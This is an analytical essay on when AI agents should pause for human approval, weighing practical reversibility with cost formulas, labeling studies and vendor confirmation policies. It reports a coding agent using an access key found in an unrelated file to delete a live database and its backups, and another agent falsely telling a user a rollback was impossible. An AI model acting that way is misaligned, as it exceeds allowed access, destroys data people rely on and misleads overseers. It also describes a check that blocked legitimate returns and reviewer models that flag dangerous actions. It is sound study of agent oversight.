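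Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, contradicts the agent by stating that a rollback includes database changes. It also warns that a rollback discards everything done after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's edits. A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the database, and the longer they worked on it, the more work a rollback would have discarded. Lemkin told Nolan that if he had known better how often such tools give false answers, "I would have challenged that".

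A similar mistake about recovery had much worse consequences at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in the company's test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway. It used an access key it had found in an unrelated file to send the command through Railway's API. The volume held the live database. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

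PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars they had booked after the copy was made, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

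Railway recovered the database, apparently in full. Crane confirmed the recovery on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the restoration took about an hour and used a separate set of disaster backups. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps these backups at another site for all customers.

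Almost all the data was restored, but this could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental businesses. Somebody presumably also had to merge the recovered database with the bookings the businesses had pieced together in the meantime. An hour's work on Friday afternoon would have prevented most of this. The delay came from not knowing that the undo existed, or whether it would work, so extra storage would not have shortened it.

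### An undo that depends on the route

Someone who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects, would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The API had no such delay. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer made the same kind of API call by hand and removed the wrong volume. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Railway's system later marked the thread as solved because it was inactive.

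After the PocketOS case, Railway extended its 48-hour recovery window to deletions made through the API. When another customer accidentally deleted a volume on May 5, an automatic reply directed them to a restoration link in their email (shawn-gay, 2026, *Postgres DB Recovery*). The change is an improvement and would help someone who notices the loss immediately. Someone who reviews an agent's work once a week has only a 2 in 7 chance of being in time, unless they see the email first.

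The new delay also covers only the deletion of a volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer posting as docrocket-mad described losing the bookings and financial records of a children's education business to a command run inside the database, which emptied it but left the volume intact. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same kind of recovery. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway treats such a command as a valid action by the user and can't reverse it unless the customer has made backups. The customer had copied the damaged database's files before restarting anything, and was trying to reconstruct the records from the database's log of changes.

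## Estimating the loss that remains after an undo

Undoing a mistake may take a few clicks, as with a file in the trash, or weeks of reconstruction, as with a database that nobody backed up. Asking for approval also has a cost, so whoever sets an agent's rules needs a rough idea of the likely loss before the agent acts. They can estimate it in four steps:

1. List everyone the action affects, including people who have never heard of the agent.
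2. Name the undo, who can perform it and how long its window lasts.
3. Estimate the chance that someone notices a mistake in time, uses the undo and finds that it works.
4. Put a price on what remains after a successful undo, and on a mistake that nobody undoes.

The third step is to multiply the chances that each part of the undo succeeds. Suppose an agent orders shoes in the wrong size. The buyer has a 90% chance of opening the box before the deadline and an 80% chance of then sending the shoes back, and the refund goes through 97% of the time, so the chance of getting the money back is only about 70%. The true figure may be lower, since American surveys found that few buyers used their cooling-off rights.

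The fourth step should include wasted time. Zhai and colleagues leave computing and waiting time out of their model because both are sunk costs by the time anyone considers a rollback. That makes sense for deciding whether to roll back, but the decision about whether the agent should ask first comes before any of that time is spent, so the time counts toward the remaining loss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly proposes measuring "unrecovered effects and cost" when restoring a system leaves consequences outside it.

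### When a pause pays for itself

The test needs six numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake.
- *d* is the chance that someone notices the mistake and undoes it in time.
- *R* is the residue, in money.
- *H* is the loss if the mistake stands.
- *k* is the chance that the user catches the mistake when the agent asks.
- *c* is the cost of asking.

If the agent acts without asking, a mistake costs *R* when someone undoes it and *H* when nobody does. The average cost of a mistake is therefore

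d·R + (1 − d)·H

and the expected loss from each action is *p* times that amount. If the agent asks first, the user bears the cost *c* every time but stops a fraction *k* of the mistakes. The others go ahead and cost as much as before, so the expected total is

c + (1 − k)·p·[d·R + (1 − d)·H]

This is less than the expected loss without asking when

k·p·[d·R + (1 − d)·H] > c

The left side is the maximum value of asking the question. Someone who relies on nominal reversibility in effect sets *d* to 1 and *R* to 0 wherever an undo exists. The left side is then zero, so a pause is never worthwhile. These values are wrong for most purchases and messages, but they are right for some actions, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, which *Task-State Governance* gives as an example of an action that users can undo "without residual impact".

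For the mistaken shoe order, suppose *p* is 0.05, *d* is 0.7 and *k* is 0.8. The residue is the €18 the buyer loses on express delivery and return postage. *H* is €80, assuming a buyer who misses the deadline can sell the €120 shoes for €40.

0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 80 = 36.60

0.8 × 0.05 × 36.60 ≈ 1.46

The question is worth about €1.46. If the user's time costs €30 an hour, a one-minute question costs €0.50, so the agent should ask. Nearly two-thirds of the €36.60 comes from cases where the buyer never returns the shoes, although these are only 30% of the mistakes.

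### Four actions compared

The next table applies the test to the shoes and three other actions, using illustrative inputs. To make the undos easier to compare, *p* is 0.05, *k* is 0.8 and *c* is €0.50 for all four.

| Action | *d* | *R* | *H* | Value of asking | Pause? | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering shoes | 0.70 | €18 | €80 | €1.46 | Yes | *p* below 1.7%, or *c* above €1.46 |
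| Emailing a supplier, with a 30-second undo and nobody watching | 0.01 | €0 | €40 | €1.58 | Yes | *H* below about €13 |
| Moving a file to the trash | 0.95 | €5 | €60 | €0.31 | No | *d* below 0.86 |
| Posting a public notice | 0.90 | €60 | €100 | €2.56 | Yes | *R* below about €3 |

The owner will almost never be there to unsend the email, so nearly all of *H* remains as loss. The email's contents matter most. If a mistake in a routine thank-you note would cost only €2, asking the owner first is worth about €0.08, so the agent should send the note without asking.

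For the file, *H* is two hours of rebuilding it, and *R* is ten minutes of finding and checking the restored copy. The verdict depends on the file going to the trash. If the agent uses a command that purges it immediately, *d* falls to 0 and the value of asking rises to €2.40.

The notice wrongly announces that the repair shop will be closed on Friday. By the time the owner corrects it, three customers have gone elsewhere, at €20 of lost profit each, and if it stays up, the shop loses five. A better undo hardly helps, because most of the loss happens before the correction. Even if the owner were certain to correct every mistake, asking would still be worth €2.40.

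Labeling whole types of action as irreversible can cause the opposite error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, always warrant approval. With these inputs, following that rule would use €0.50 worth of the owner's attention to save €0.31 each time the agent put a file in the trash.

### What the user can catch

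A *k* of 0.8 is plausible if the question states the shoe size, because most people know their own, but it is far too high for work that is hard to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. They fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they did not, which suggests that a higher *k* often comes with a higher *c*.

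The way an agent presents its work also affects both numbers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the list and about seven with the flowchart. At €30 an hour, nine minutes cost €4.50, more than asking is worth for any action in the table.

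Both studies tested the review of finished work, which is harder than answering a short question about a purchase, so their percentages do not apply directly to the shoes. But they do show that *k* and *c* should come from the same kind of review. Combining the *k* of a careful review with the *c* of a quick glance overstates the value of pauses.

The value of a question also depends on how many others the user gets. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. For these users *k* is zero. In 31 reports the prompts were uninformative, typically showing a command without explaining its effect on the files. The formula covers one action at a time, so it doesn't account for how each extra prompt reduces the user's attention to the others.

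A less obvious problem with *d* is that the mistakes a user would catch when asked, such as a wrong shoe size, are probably also the ones they would notice soonest afterwards. The pause therefore prevents mistakes that were more likely than average to be undone. If *d* were 0.9 for the shoe mistakes that the user would catch, asking would still be worthwhile, but its value would fall from €1.46 to €0.97.

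### The cost of waiting

An opportunity can disappear while the agent waits for an answer. Let *s* be the chance of this and *L* the resulting loss. The loss matters only if the action was right, so the test becomes

k·p·[d·R + (1 − d)·H] > c + (1 − p)·s·L

Suppose an agent finds a €60 concert ticket that nobody can return or resell. A mistaken purchase wastes the full €60, so asking the user first is worth 0.8 × 0.05 × 60, or €2.40, which is more than the €0.50 of attention it takes. But the user usually takes an hour to answer, there is a 10% chance that the concert sells out in that hour, and missing it would be a €25 loss to them. The expected loss from waiting is 0.95 × 0.1 × 25, or about €2.38. Adding the €0.50 gives €2.88, which exceeds the €2.40 benefit of asking, so the agent should buy the ticket at once even though it can't undo the purchase. If the user usually answered within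 a minute, the expected loss from waiting would be close to zero, and the agent should ask.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person's attention. It separates the losses from interrupting the person, from the time needed to answer, and from each period of delay. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because it can keep working while the person answers. The concert agent could ask for a price limit and acceptable dates before the tickets go on sale. The paper also shows that the best order for answering waiting questions depends on all of them together, so scoring each agent's question separately is not enough to find it.

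### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

The pause test is a version of a rule that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked whether to do so, or did nothing. Horvitz based the choice on *expected utility*, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *g* be the probability, judging by the email, that the user wants the action. If the action is worth *W* when they want it and *U* when they don't, the expected utility of acting is

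g·W + (1 − g)·U Similar equations give the value of asking and of doing nothing, and the program chooses the best of the three. This typically produces two thresholds. Below the lower one the program does nothing, between the two it asks, and above the higher one it acts.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in another task, so the program should be surer before it opens one. For online actions, *d·R + (1 − d)·H* gives the loss from an unwanted action. In LookOut, that loss was usually just the trouble of closing a window.

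Solving the pause test for *p* gives the chance of error above which the agent should ask:

p* = c / (k·[d·R + (1 − d)·H])

With the inputs in the table, this is 1.7% for the shoes, 1.6% for the email, 8.1% for the file and 1.0% for the notice. An agent that asked whenever it was less than 95% sure would therefore ask too often about files and far too rarely about notices. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which treats Horvitz's analysis as one case of a broader rule, also finds that a fixed probability threshold is not guaranteed to be optimal when other features of the actions vary.

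Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a similar test for voice agents. If *G* is the gain from a correct action, *C* the cost of a wrong one and *κ* the effort of answering a question, the agent should act without asking only if its chance of being right is at least

1 − κ/(G + C)

If *G* is 1 and *κ* is 0.3, an action with *C* = 1 requires 85% confidence, and one with *C* = 10 requires 97%. The formula includes *G* because an answer that reveals a mistake also lets the agent take the right action instead. The pause test omits this benefit, so it slightly undervalues a question that gets the buyer the right shoes sooner.

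In simulations by Latif and colleagues, accounting for how serious an error would be reduced wrong high-risk actions from 1.4% to 0.05% or less. In their tests on recorded audio, the system made serious errors about five times as often when it received no information about risk.

Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, becomes important when the stakes are very high. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows that beyond a certain level of possible harm, checking with an imperfect verifier is a waste, because no answer it could give would justify acting. Suppose a mistake would cost €10,000, the chance of one is 5%, and the user catches 80% of mistakes and approves every correct action. Of the actions that the user approves, about 1% are still mistakes:

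(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 0.0104

The expected loss after approval is therefore about €104. If the action is worth only €50 to the user, the agent should skip it without asking, although the pause test alone would have led it to ask.

### Option value and costly reversibility

Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s, mostly about land and factories. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped establish that the chance to learn more can justify delaying such a decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a government could turn into farmland. If the government clears the forest now, it can't choose preservation later. If it waits, it may learn how valuable the forest is and still have both choices. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from waiting for this information.

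A hotel booking works the same way. Suppose a non-refundable room costs €120 and is worth €200 to a user who is going to a conference, but there is a 20% chance the organizers will call it off. The user will find out tomorrow, and the price won't change. Booking now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 120, or €40 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × (200 − 120), or €64, so waiting gains €24. If the user could cancel for €18, booking now would be worth €60.40, and waiting would gain only €3.60.

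An approval pause is a short wait for information from the user. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty, which corresponds to a *k* of zero. It also notes that irreversibility comes in degrees. A cleared forest may grow back and look much like the old one but have different ecological features, which is an example of residue. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value, which measures the value of learning, from the option value in investment theory, which measures the net value of waiting. The pause test is closer to the second because it subtracts the burden of asking.

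*Costly reversibility* means that someone can reverse a decision, but only at a loss. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, Abel and Eberly (1996) analyze a firm that can sell its equipment only for less than it paid. They find that even when the gap between purchase and resale price is small, the firm's costs of using equipment are closer to those under complete irreversibility than to those under free reversal. This result applies to firms that keep adjusting to changing conditions, so it does not imply that losing €18 on one pair of shoes is equivalent to losing €120. But it is a good reason not to round small losses down to zero for an agent that often changes its plans, since five orders and returns at €18 each cost €90.

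*The Option Value of Returns*, which uses data from a mail-order company, estimates that the option to return women's footwear is worth more than $15 per purchase to customers on average. Kellogg Insight puts the figure at $15.81 a pair for shoes costing around $50, compared with $3.19 for men's tops. *How much do online consumers really value free product returns?*, a study of eBay, finds that a non-refundable charge for the original shipping "quickly erodes" what buyers think a return policy is worth.

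In the shoe example, the right to return reduces the expected loss by only 0.05 × 0.7 × (80 − 18), or €2.17. The reduction is probably much larger for shoppers, because shoes often disappoint even when the order was correct. Users can't know this beforehand because they haven't tried the shoes on, so an agent that pauses for approval should still prefer a seller that accepts returns.

People also seem to consider what they would lose by waiting. Kling, List and Zhao studied buyers and sellers of sports cards and found that buyers would pay more when the purchase was hard to delay and less when it was hard to reverse.

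### Where the formula strains

The formula includes other people's losses only if someone adds them to *R* and *H*. Suppose an agent invites twelve people to a meeting at the wrong time, and the owner always notices and cancels it. The owner's residue is almost nothing. But if each guest loses a minute to the invitation and another to the cancellation, and two of them each spend five minutes moving other appointments, the guests lose 34 minutes, or €17 at €30 an hour. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 0.05 × 17, or €0.68, and the agent should pause.

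The owner has little reason to agree, because they pay the €0.50 while the guests get the benefit. Economists find the same conflict in land development. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds that private decision-makers invest more than is best for society when development has environmental costs. An owner who chooses *R* alone will probably set it too low.

Some harms have no market price, such as disclosing a colleague's diagnosis. Instead of pricing such a harm, one can often calculate how large it would have to be to justify a pause. For the unwatched email, that threshold is about €13, and hardly anyone would consider the disclosure less serious than that. This leaves open whether such harms belong in the calculation at all. Pricing also matters when the harm is less extreme. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of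 waiting mattered considerably less than conventional questions about what the forests were worth.

The probabilities are often guesses too. An owner can look up a return deadline, but *p* depends on the agent, the task and how clear the instructions were. If an agent makes about 60 orders without a mistake, its owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, provided the orders are alike and independent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1.7%, where the shoe order no longer needs a pause, takes about 175 orders without a mistake. A small business may not place that many similar orders in a year, and the old record could be a poor guide to the error rate of a new version of the model.

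The owner also can't tell from an average error rate which order is likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. When nobody can estimate *p* for a particular action, comparing a plausible range with the threshold is more useful. If the chance of a mistaken notice is between 2% and 10%, the agent should ask, because the whole range is above the 1.0% threshold. For the file in the trash, the same range includes the 8.1% threshold, so the owner would need either a better estimate of *p* or a more dependable undo.

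## How well people and models judge reversibility

The pause test requires estimating how likely an undo is to succeed and what it would leave behind. Nobody can work these out for every click, so many systems rely on labels such as "reversible" or "destructive" that a person or an AI model assigned beforehand. If two careful judges would label the same action differently, whether the agent pauses depends on who labeled it.

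### Separating the undo from what it leaves

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025), in *From Interaction to Impact*, classified the effects of actions an agent might take in phone apps. They began with three levels of reversibility: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. In four one-hour workshops, 12 experts on AI safety, language models and user interfaces concluded that this scale was too simple, so the researchers replaced it with two separate categories.

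| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How can someone reverse the action? | At once; in several steps; in several steps before a deadline; differently at different stages; only with outside help |
| What happens when they do? | The earlier state returns; the original change stays visible; the reversal has other side effects |

How reversible an order is, for example, depends on its stage, and cancelling it may trigger confirmation emails, which count as a side effect. The two categories roughly match *d* and *R* in the pause test, and they can describe an action that takes one click to undo but still leaves many effects behind. The workshops also led to a category for effects on other people, partly because nobody can "unsee" a sensitive message.

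### Agreement among annotators and models

To test the categories, researchers had 15 participants use real apps and record actions they would not want an agent to take by itself. They combined the 209 usable recordings with 1,228 from two existing datasets, MoTIF and AndroidControl. Two trained annotators labeled each recording, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed in only 55.5% of cases on how to reverse the action, but in 90.5% on the effects of reversing it.

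Five models showed a similar gap. Depending on the model and prompt, they matched the final labels for how to reverse the action in 46.6% to 67.1% of cases, and the labels for the effects of reversing it in 84.2% to 98.3%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that residue is easy to judge. A likelier explanation is that most of the recordings had none. Browsing and searching made up 73.0% of the MoTIF recordings and 61.8% of those from AndroidControl, compared with 21.5% of the new ones, or about 60% overall. Going back from a search page restores the earlier state, so one answer is right most of the time. Suppose two annotators each gave that answer for a random 95% of recordings and the same alternative for the rest. They would agree 90.5% of the time without looking at the screen:

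0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

The models' scores also fit this explanation. Apple's MM1.5 did best on residue, with 98.3%, when its prompt only described the categories. With the same prompt, it could not give usable answers about how to reverse an action. When the prompt added worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, its score on residue fell to 89.9%. Four of the five models did best on residue with the simplest of the three prompts, as one would expect if they were mostly repeating the most common answer. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each label occurred, so this explanation remains an inference.

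One of the worked examples may also have misled the models. In it, a user resigns by messaging their boss in an app that lets them retract messages within two minutes. According to the example, retracting the message returns everything to the initial state, although the boss may already have read it. The message's overall impact is still rated as significant because of the social consequences. A rule based on the overall rating would therefore stop the agent, while one based only on residue would let it resign on the user's behalf.

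The models were not much better at judging overall impact. On the new recordings, the best one matched the annotators' rating of minimal, moderate or significant in 58.4% of cases, while always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%. The models often overestimated the impact. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as significant when the history was already empty.

### Measurements on newer models

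*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) contains human risk labels for 4,939 actions on 193 websites. Its three risk levels combine reversibility with who is affected. Adding an item to a cart is low risk because the user can easily undo it and nobody else is involved, whereas sending an email or posting a review is high risk. These levels are closer to practical reversibility than a label based only on whether an action can be undone, but a single label can't show whether an action is high risk because it is permanent or because it affects other people.

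The leading models at the time chose the right risk level in less than 60% of cases. Training a small model on the labels raised its accuracy from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. Some errors came from judging a button by its name. One model rated a "Checkout" button as high risk, although clicking it did not necessarily place an order. Models also tended to flag the intermediate pages of a passport application, where nothing happens until the user clicks "Submit".

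Results from late 2026 look much better, though the question was easier. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon read the code of 366 tools and decided whether each was destructive. They agreed on 89%, with a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people then labeled 60 of the tools and settled each label by discussion. They were sure about 56, and their answer matched the models' label for 51 of those.

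In all five mismatches, the models called an action destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The instructions probably encouraged this by defining a destructive tool as one that deletes, overwrites, sends, pays or runs arbitrary commands, with an effect that is hard to undo. A model can label most tools correctly by recognizing the verb, without working out whether an undo would succeed. The 89% is therefore not comparable with the earlier scores of 46.6% to 67.1%, which were for choosing among several kinds of undo.

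Models may also fail to notice an irreversible step that they could identify if asked. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested this in an artificial setting where an agent can travel back in time once and change anything except facts it has already read. Reading the wrong record can therefore make the task impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the much older GPT-4o-mini read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did. For Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, a one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these readings, and repeating it at every record prevented most of them, but nothing helped GPT-4o-mini. Real agents may likewise assume that reading has no consequences, for example when they open a message that sends a read receipt.

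### Five classes for agents' tools

Waghmare and Sufi tested specific undo commands in their recovery experiments. They also propose five classes that an agent's software can check before calling a tool.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its user can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
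| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class also covers changes to access and credentials | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without authorization |

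If an action has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. A tool the software does not recognize is R4 unless its developer's description is trusted and supports a lower class.

Classifying disclosure requires a convention because so many online actions inform somebody. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, so the repair shop's email to the supplier would be R4. If a change merely triggers a notification, the class depends on whether the change can be reversed. If the agent marks a repair as finished on a shared job board, the action could therefore still be R1, even if the board automatically emails three colleagues.

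This convention is practical, since otherwise almost any change in shared software would require approval, but it leaves out some residue. Three colleagues who glance at an email lose very little, but if the board emails the customer, who then drives over to collect a car that isn't ready, the notification matters more than the entry on the board. The convention also fits awkwardly with the requirement that no outsider has seen an R1 change. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification may choose a higher class.

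### How stable the classes are

The researchers, with help from AI, assigned a class to each of 536 MCP tools and published the result as a registry. Shaad Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Sufi rated the first nine interactively and approved batches of AI-proposed ratings for the other 139. Of the 148, 75 ratings matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

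The review kept the class for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, the two ends of the scale, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three classes between them. Of the 31 tools in the restorable class, one stayed, 15 moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Under the suggested policy, an agent could have used all 31 without asking based on their original classes, but only one based on the reviewed classes.

As in the phone study, overall agreement depends heavily on the proportion of easy cases. The review deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, although these are rare. If the same results held across the whole registry, where 62% of tools are R0, agreement would rise from 51% to about 74% without anyone judging the difficult tools any better.

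Neither figure measures accuracy. The reviewer had helped write the study and saw the AI's suggestions, so the check was not independent, and the registry's labels were drafts. The AI was wrong at least once, when it proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it had overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. But the review does show that people who know the definitions well can still revise half of their own labels.

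### Labels supplied by the tools

In MCP, developers can annotate their own tools to indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these annotations into their classes and compared the results with the registry for 481 tools. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that reach outside systems became R4. The rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not.

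The registry and the annotations differed for 118 tools, or 24.5%. Here too, the read-only tools inflate the agreement rate. Among the 178 tools that the registry puts above R0, the annotations gave the same class for only 83. For 61 tools, the difference determined whether the agent would ask for approval. It would ask only under the annotations for 41 of them, and only under the registry for the other 20. Ten of those 20 were irreversible according to the registry but read-only according to their annotations.

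No combination of annotations produces R2, because developers cannot indicate that a refund or other compensation exists. All 13 R2 tools in the comparison were therefore misclassified, 11 as R4 and two as R1. An order that the buyer could cancel for a small fee would be grouped with either permanent actions, such as leaking a document, or harmless ones, such as making an edit with a saved copy. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, reach the same conclusion from the MCP specification, which has no annotation for compensation or for checking whether a call took effect.

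Many tools have no annotations. In a random sample of servers, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 26.0% of 98,291 tools lacked annotations, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools in their sample and annotated every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% lacked annotations. MCP treats an unannotated tool as destructive by default, so an agent that followed the annotations strictly would ask before an unannotated search as well as before an unannotated deletion.

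### What the disagreements are about

Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as overlooking the file option. Others arise because judges make different assumptions about the same action, and a better-informed judge would not necessarily settle them.

One assumption behind a judgment of reversibility is which effects count. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Two people could describe the withdrawal correctly and still disagree about whether the offer was reversible, because one considers only the offer and the other includes the supplier's reaction.

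Judges may also have different people in mind when they ask whether "someone" can undo an action. For example, an administrator's agent can restore files from SharePoint's second recycle bin, but an ordinary employee's agent can't easily recover them, so a single reversibility label for the delete command would be wrong for one of the two agents.

Reviewers may also differ on whether to allow for failure. The five classes describe a call that succeeds as requested. But if a payment request times out, the agent may not be able to tell whether the money has gone. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it issues a refund without checking, it may return money it never took. A reviewer who considers these possibilities has reason to choose a higher class than one who follows the definition and assumes success.

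The label "reversible" leaves out who can undo an action, how long they have, and whether anyone has already relied on the result. A more useful entry for the shop's shared drive would be "anyone with access to the trash folder can restore the file for 30 days, provided nobody outside the shop has relied on the change". An agent's software could check the deadline and its own access rights, and a person could see all three conditions. This detail matters most for the classes in the middle of the scale, where reviewers disagree and the decision to pause often depends on how reversible the action is. For an ordinary web search or a message to a stranger, a plain label is usually enough.

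### When a rule follows the label too closely

An accurate reversibility label can still lead to a bad decision. *POLAR* describes a program that checks a hand-written catalogue before an agent changes anything and blocks the change if the catalogue lists no good enough way to reverse it. In simulated customer service for a retailer, the program most often blocked returns, exchanges and order cancellations, because the catalogue listed them as having irreversible external effects. Task scores fell for five of the six agents, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213.

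A return can be hard to reverse, as the catalogue indicated, but it is also how a buyer undoes a purchase. By blocking returns because they might be permanent, the program was preventing agents from correcting mistakes. The records don't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm, and many may have been what the customer wanted.

The program did better with airline bookings, where it raised the scores of four agents by 0.11 to 0.18. It is unclear how much of this gain came from judging reversibility. In a separate test with one of those agents, the researchers removed from the program's catalogue every method of undoing a change that applied to the airline's tools, so the program refused almost any change. The agent's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full catalogue. For a weak agent that often made wrong bookings, blocking nearly everything worked about as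 well as checking what could be undone.

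## What current agents stop to ask about

A company that sells an agent has to decide which actions need approval without knowing what each user will ask for. In its first published policy on this, OpenAI considered how easily someone could reverse the result. Its newer rules, like Anthropic's, depend more on the type of action and on whether the user authorized it.

### Reversibility, type of action and authorization

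In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. The accompanying safety report, *Operator System Card* (2025), says OpenAI ranked tasks and actions by the potential harm to the user or others and by "the ease of reversing any negative outcomes". This is close to practical reversibility because it includes other people and considers outcomes as well as actions. In one of the card's examples, buying the wrong shoes could inconvenience and frustrate the user, so OpenAI required safeguards before the purchase, even though people can usually return shoes.

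OpenAI listed risky actions in advance, including financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events, and wanted Operator to ask before finalizing "actions that affect the state of the world". Operator therefore needed to recognize the type of action, which is easier than estimating which effects would remain after an undo. It had to refuse some tasks entirely, such as buying or selling stocks.

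On email sites and some others, Operator also had a "watch mode", which paused its work if the user became inactive or left the page. This made short undo windows more useful, because a user who was watching Gmail had a reasonable chance of stopping a bad email within 30 seconds.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a policy that OpenAI sets for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can add for products they build on the model, so two agents that run on the same model may ask about different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists actions that require approval under that model's default policy, including sending certain communications and making purchases.

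In September 2026 OpenAI also launched "dots", agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra and can start work without a new request. They have their own confirmation policy. A second model, Auto-review, checks some of their commands and can block them. In OpenAI's tests of Auto-review, an action is destructive if it deletes or damages more than the user intended, so permanently deleting a folder at the user's request would not count.

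Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that uses separate models to catch "dangerous actions that aren't aligned with user intent" and runs other actions without asking the user.

Checking authorization is a good way to catch an agent that does more than its user wanted, but it is less useful when the agent makes a mistake in doing what the user asked. Suppose the owner of the repair shop asks for a notice that the shop will close "on Friday", meaning Friday of next week, and the agent announces that it will close this Friday. A reviewing model would approve the notice because the owner had clearly asked for one about Friday, and only the owner could have corrected the date.

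Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent, comes closer to checking for practical reversibility. Its approval prompt includes questions about whether undoing an action would take complex steps and whether the action would affect other people. Those questions could lead the agent to flag the shop's notice and the meeting invitation to twelve people, even though both have a simple delete button.

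| System | What mainly decides whether to pause or block | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether the action is on a list based on harm and ease of reversal | A harmful action that is not on the list |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's rules for risky actions, plus any rules the developer adds | Much the same, depending on the developer |
| Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode | Whether the user authorized or intended the action | An authorized action carried out wrongly |
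| Magentic-UI | How complex the undo is and whether others are affected | An undo that looks simple but fails |

### The mistakes in Operator's first test

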